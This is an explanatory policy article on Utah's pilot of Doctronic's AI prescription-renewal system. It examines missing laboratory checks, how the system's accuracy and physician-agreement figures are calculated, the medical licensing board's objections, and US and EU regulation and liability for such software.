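The agreement requires the system to ask about monitoring tests but not to obtain any results. For example, the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot might go home on rivaroxaban and later request another 90 days. The kidneys remove part of this drug, and doctors avoid it when kidney function is very poor. She could prove her identity, photograph the bottle and truthfully answer that she had a blood test in the spring, and the agreement would not require the system to find out what the test showed.

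Surescripts data would not fill this gap. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office calls the data "a fill record" and says a full health record might add information such as creatinine results, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a discharge summary showing that a hospital doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. The office also acknowledges that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot mainly treats.

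Even so, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why. Requiring records would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults. Many ordinary renewals also rest on limited information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent laboratory results, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency 30-day refill based on the pharmacy's own records.

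The office's other main argument, that the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. The list includes metformin, spironolactone and levothyroxine, for which doctors usually monitor kidney function, potassium and thyroid hormone respectively. The same memo gives metformin as an example of a drug for which creatinine matters.

The memo proposes stricter checks for some drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any. Current laboratory values would have to be on file before the renewal, and a physician would reassess kidney function at about 90 days. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the memo proposes a basic metabolic panel, which measures creatinine and potassium among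 other things, within 30 days of the first refill.

The anticoagulant proposal would require a "current" laboratory value before the drug reached the patient, but it doesn't state how recent the value must be or which result should block the renewal. The memo also recommends removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has dropped two drugs but doesn't name them. It is unclear whether the laboratory requirements have taken effect.

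### What the 99.2% figure measures

Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which the company's two founders co-wrote. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeats the 99.2% figure.

The study tested urgent care, which usually begins with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug is still safe for someone who already takes it. The study also compared final plans, so it would count matching plans as agreement even if the clinician, the system or both had skipped a check, such as asking about kidney function.

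Agreement on treatment appears to have been a lenient measure. The plans agreed in 496 cases and the diagnoses in only 405, so in at least 91 cases the plans agreed although the diagnoses differed. That may be medically reasonable, since different illnesses can need the same treatment, but it means a matching plan reveals little about the reasoning behind it.

A system that approved every renewal request without checking anything could score just as well. If 8 of 1,000 patients had developed a condition that made their drug unsafe, it would be right in 99.2% of cases.

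### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot itself in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the main percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they would give approximately these numbers:

- 655 renewals that the system recommended and the reviewing physician accepted
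- 65 renewals that the system recommended but for which the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result
- 193 cases that the system referred to a physician, who agreed with the referral
- 87 cases that the system referred to a physician, who considered it overly cautious

The 65 cases are the most relevant to skipped checks, because in each one a physician thought a needed fact was missing. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually disagreed with the first. Overall, at least one of the two accepted 97% of the system's recommendations, leaving about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither accepted.

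The 97% figure is generous because only one physician had to accept a recommendation for it to count. If two physicians each accepted 90% of recommendations independently of each other, at least one would accept 99%. The physicians also judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the physicians might not have known about it either.

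Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic's agreement includes a benchmark for how often physicians agree with the system but sets no minimum. Legion Health's later renewal pilot must have an agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both if the state counted only the first physician's decision.

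The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It rates disagreements between the system and physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about obvious dangers, but physicians were approving every renewal, and most skipped checks do no harm.

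### The medical licensing board's objections

At a March 2026 meeting with the AI office's director, several members of Utah's medical licensing board objected that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The board formally called for a halt to the pilot on 20 April, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

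The board recommended immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient for side effects, contraindications and new interactions, and that patients who miss this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also cited the questions about side effects, interactions and allergies. They have since set up a joint working group with the board.

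Doctronic's founders have defended the system in interviews. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Adam Oskowitz, a physician, had already called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor" in January. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, later told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" in choosing drugs for the first list. Neither statement addresses the board's point about reassessing patients.

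The state's reply is convincing about the risk of renewals that no human sees, at least while physicians approve each one, but less convincing about the risk of missing clinical information. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a commentator who notes that Doctronic's system can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. A physician who reviews the system's questions and answers can't measure it either. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the state that renewals often require judgement about overdue laboratory work.

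### Physician review in late 2026

In October 2026, physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Accounts published up to early November do not report a move to the second phase. The agreement's original 12-month term ended on 24 October, and it could be extended once, by up to 12 months. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but did not mention the length of any extension.

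The agreement requires physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance. In the second phase, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and later they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that physicians will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. If a check was skipped, a later review can stop the patient from taking more of an unsafe drug, but with a 10% sample, nine out of ten renewals would not get that review.

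Utah has since approved other pilots, including one in which August AI will also renew existing prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI's system will check each request against Surescripts and screen for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality. HealthDay reports that the company needs regulators' written approval before it can reduce human oversight. A third company, Nolla Health, can issue first-time prescriptions for eight topical acne treatments.

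### When US law exempts decision support

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, however, some decision support has been exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

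1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

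In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The guidance couldn't remove the fourth condition because it is in the statute.

A program that suggests an enoxaparin dose to a hospital doctor could qualify for the exemption. A system that renewed prescriptions before a professional reviewed them almost certainly could not, because it would not be making a recommendation to a professional. That doesn't settle whether the FDA would regulate it as a device. In January the agency declined to comment on the Utah pilot and told Politico that it was outside its purview. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*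 (2026) reports that some medical experts think the FDA should regulate it.

### Whether independent review reveals a skipped check

A program could recommend the full dose of enoxaparin for the woman with the leg clot and give her diagnosis, her weight and the standard dose as the basis. A doctor could check all three and still not notice that her kidney function was missing from the basis.

The FDA's 2022 guidance partly addressed this by recommending that software show relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, including missing or unexpected input data. A dose calculator with a field for creatinine could easily do this by displaying "creatinine: missing". A language model that accepts free text has no fixed list of inputs, so someone has to decide that creatinine is an expected input before the software can report it as missing.

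The fourth condition therefore makes a skipped check easier to find but does not ensure that anyone finds it. It covers what the software lets a doctor do, so a program can meet it even if a hurried doctor accepts the dose after a glance. Automation bias makes such quick acceptance more likely. The exemption would give better protection if the basis of a recommendation had to include each precondition, the value found and its date.

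### EU duties for medical software

European law covers more of this software. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry group Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and an outside body must assess software in these classes before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must also identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended.

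The AI Act adds further duties for AI in devices that need this outside assessment, which it classes as high-risk. Several of them could help prevent skipped checks:

- The developer must manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, which should include testing how it handles missing facts.
- The system must keep logs, which could show whether it retrieved a creatinine result before recommending a dose.
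- The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must take automation bias into account.
- A hospital that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose. Supplying last year's creatinine for today's dose could breach this duty.

An amendment postponed these requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which originally had to comply from August 2027. In a separate reform of the device rules, the European Commission has also proposed to stop applying most of the AI Act's high-risk duties directly to medical devices. Until the AI Act's duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation is the main safeguard.

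### Rules that name a precondition

Neither the US exemption nor the EU rules require software to verify a specific fact about a patient, such as creatinine clearance before enoxaparin. The EU requires manufacturers to control risks, but they must work out which facts matter for each drug. An assessor could reject a dosing program that ignored kidney function, but the duty to check it would come from the manufacturer's risk analysis and the medical evidence.

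Utah's agreement names some preconditions, including the patient's identity, an existing prescription and current allergies. It doesn't name any laboratory values. Legion Health's pilot goes further in one respect, since its system must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidality or signs of mania. But that rule is weaker than one requiring the system to find out whether the patient is pregnant.

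Drug labels are much more specific. The enoxaparin label, for example, gives the creatinine clearance at which the dose changes. But in the United States, a label doesn't generally bind the doctor who prescribes the drug. The FDA can impose a binding check on an especially dangerous drug through a special safety programme. A pharmacy can't dispense isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, to a patient who could become pregnant unless the programme has a record of a recent negative pregnancy test. Extending such checks to every drug whose dose depends on kidney function would mean maintaining a very large set of rules.

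### Responsibility for a skipped check

In an ordinary US malpractice case, a patient must show that a clinician failed to provide reasonable care and that the failure caused an injury. A skipped check that does no harm usually gives the patient no claim, so lawsuits reveal only a small share of skipped checks. A doctor who accepts a software recommendation generally remains responsible for the prescription. If she ordered the full dose of enoxaparin without checking the woman's kidneys, the lack of a software prompt to check them would be a poor defence.

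Under Utah's agreement, the state licensing division won't take enforcement action over authorised renewals against Doctronic or against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the company. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

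In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to two provisions in Doctronic's terms of service. One claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the other limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the liability clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford also found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors that injure patients.

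In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, in some technically complex cases, to presume that a product was defective. This could help a patient who suspects that a system never checked her kidney function but can't see how it reached its decision.

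Proving that the system skipped a check in Utah would also depend on its records. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review, but exempts the system from the usual telehealth duty to make medical records available to each patient. So an injured patient might need a court order to find out whether the system had asked about her last blood test.
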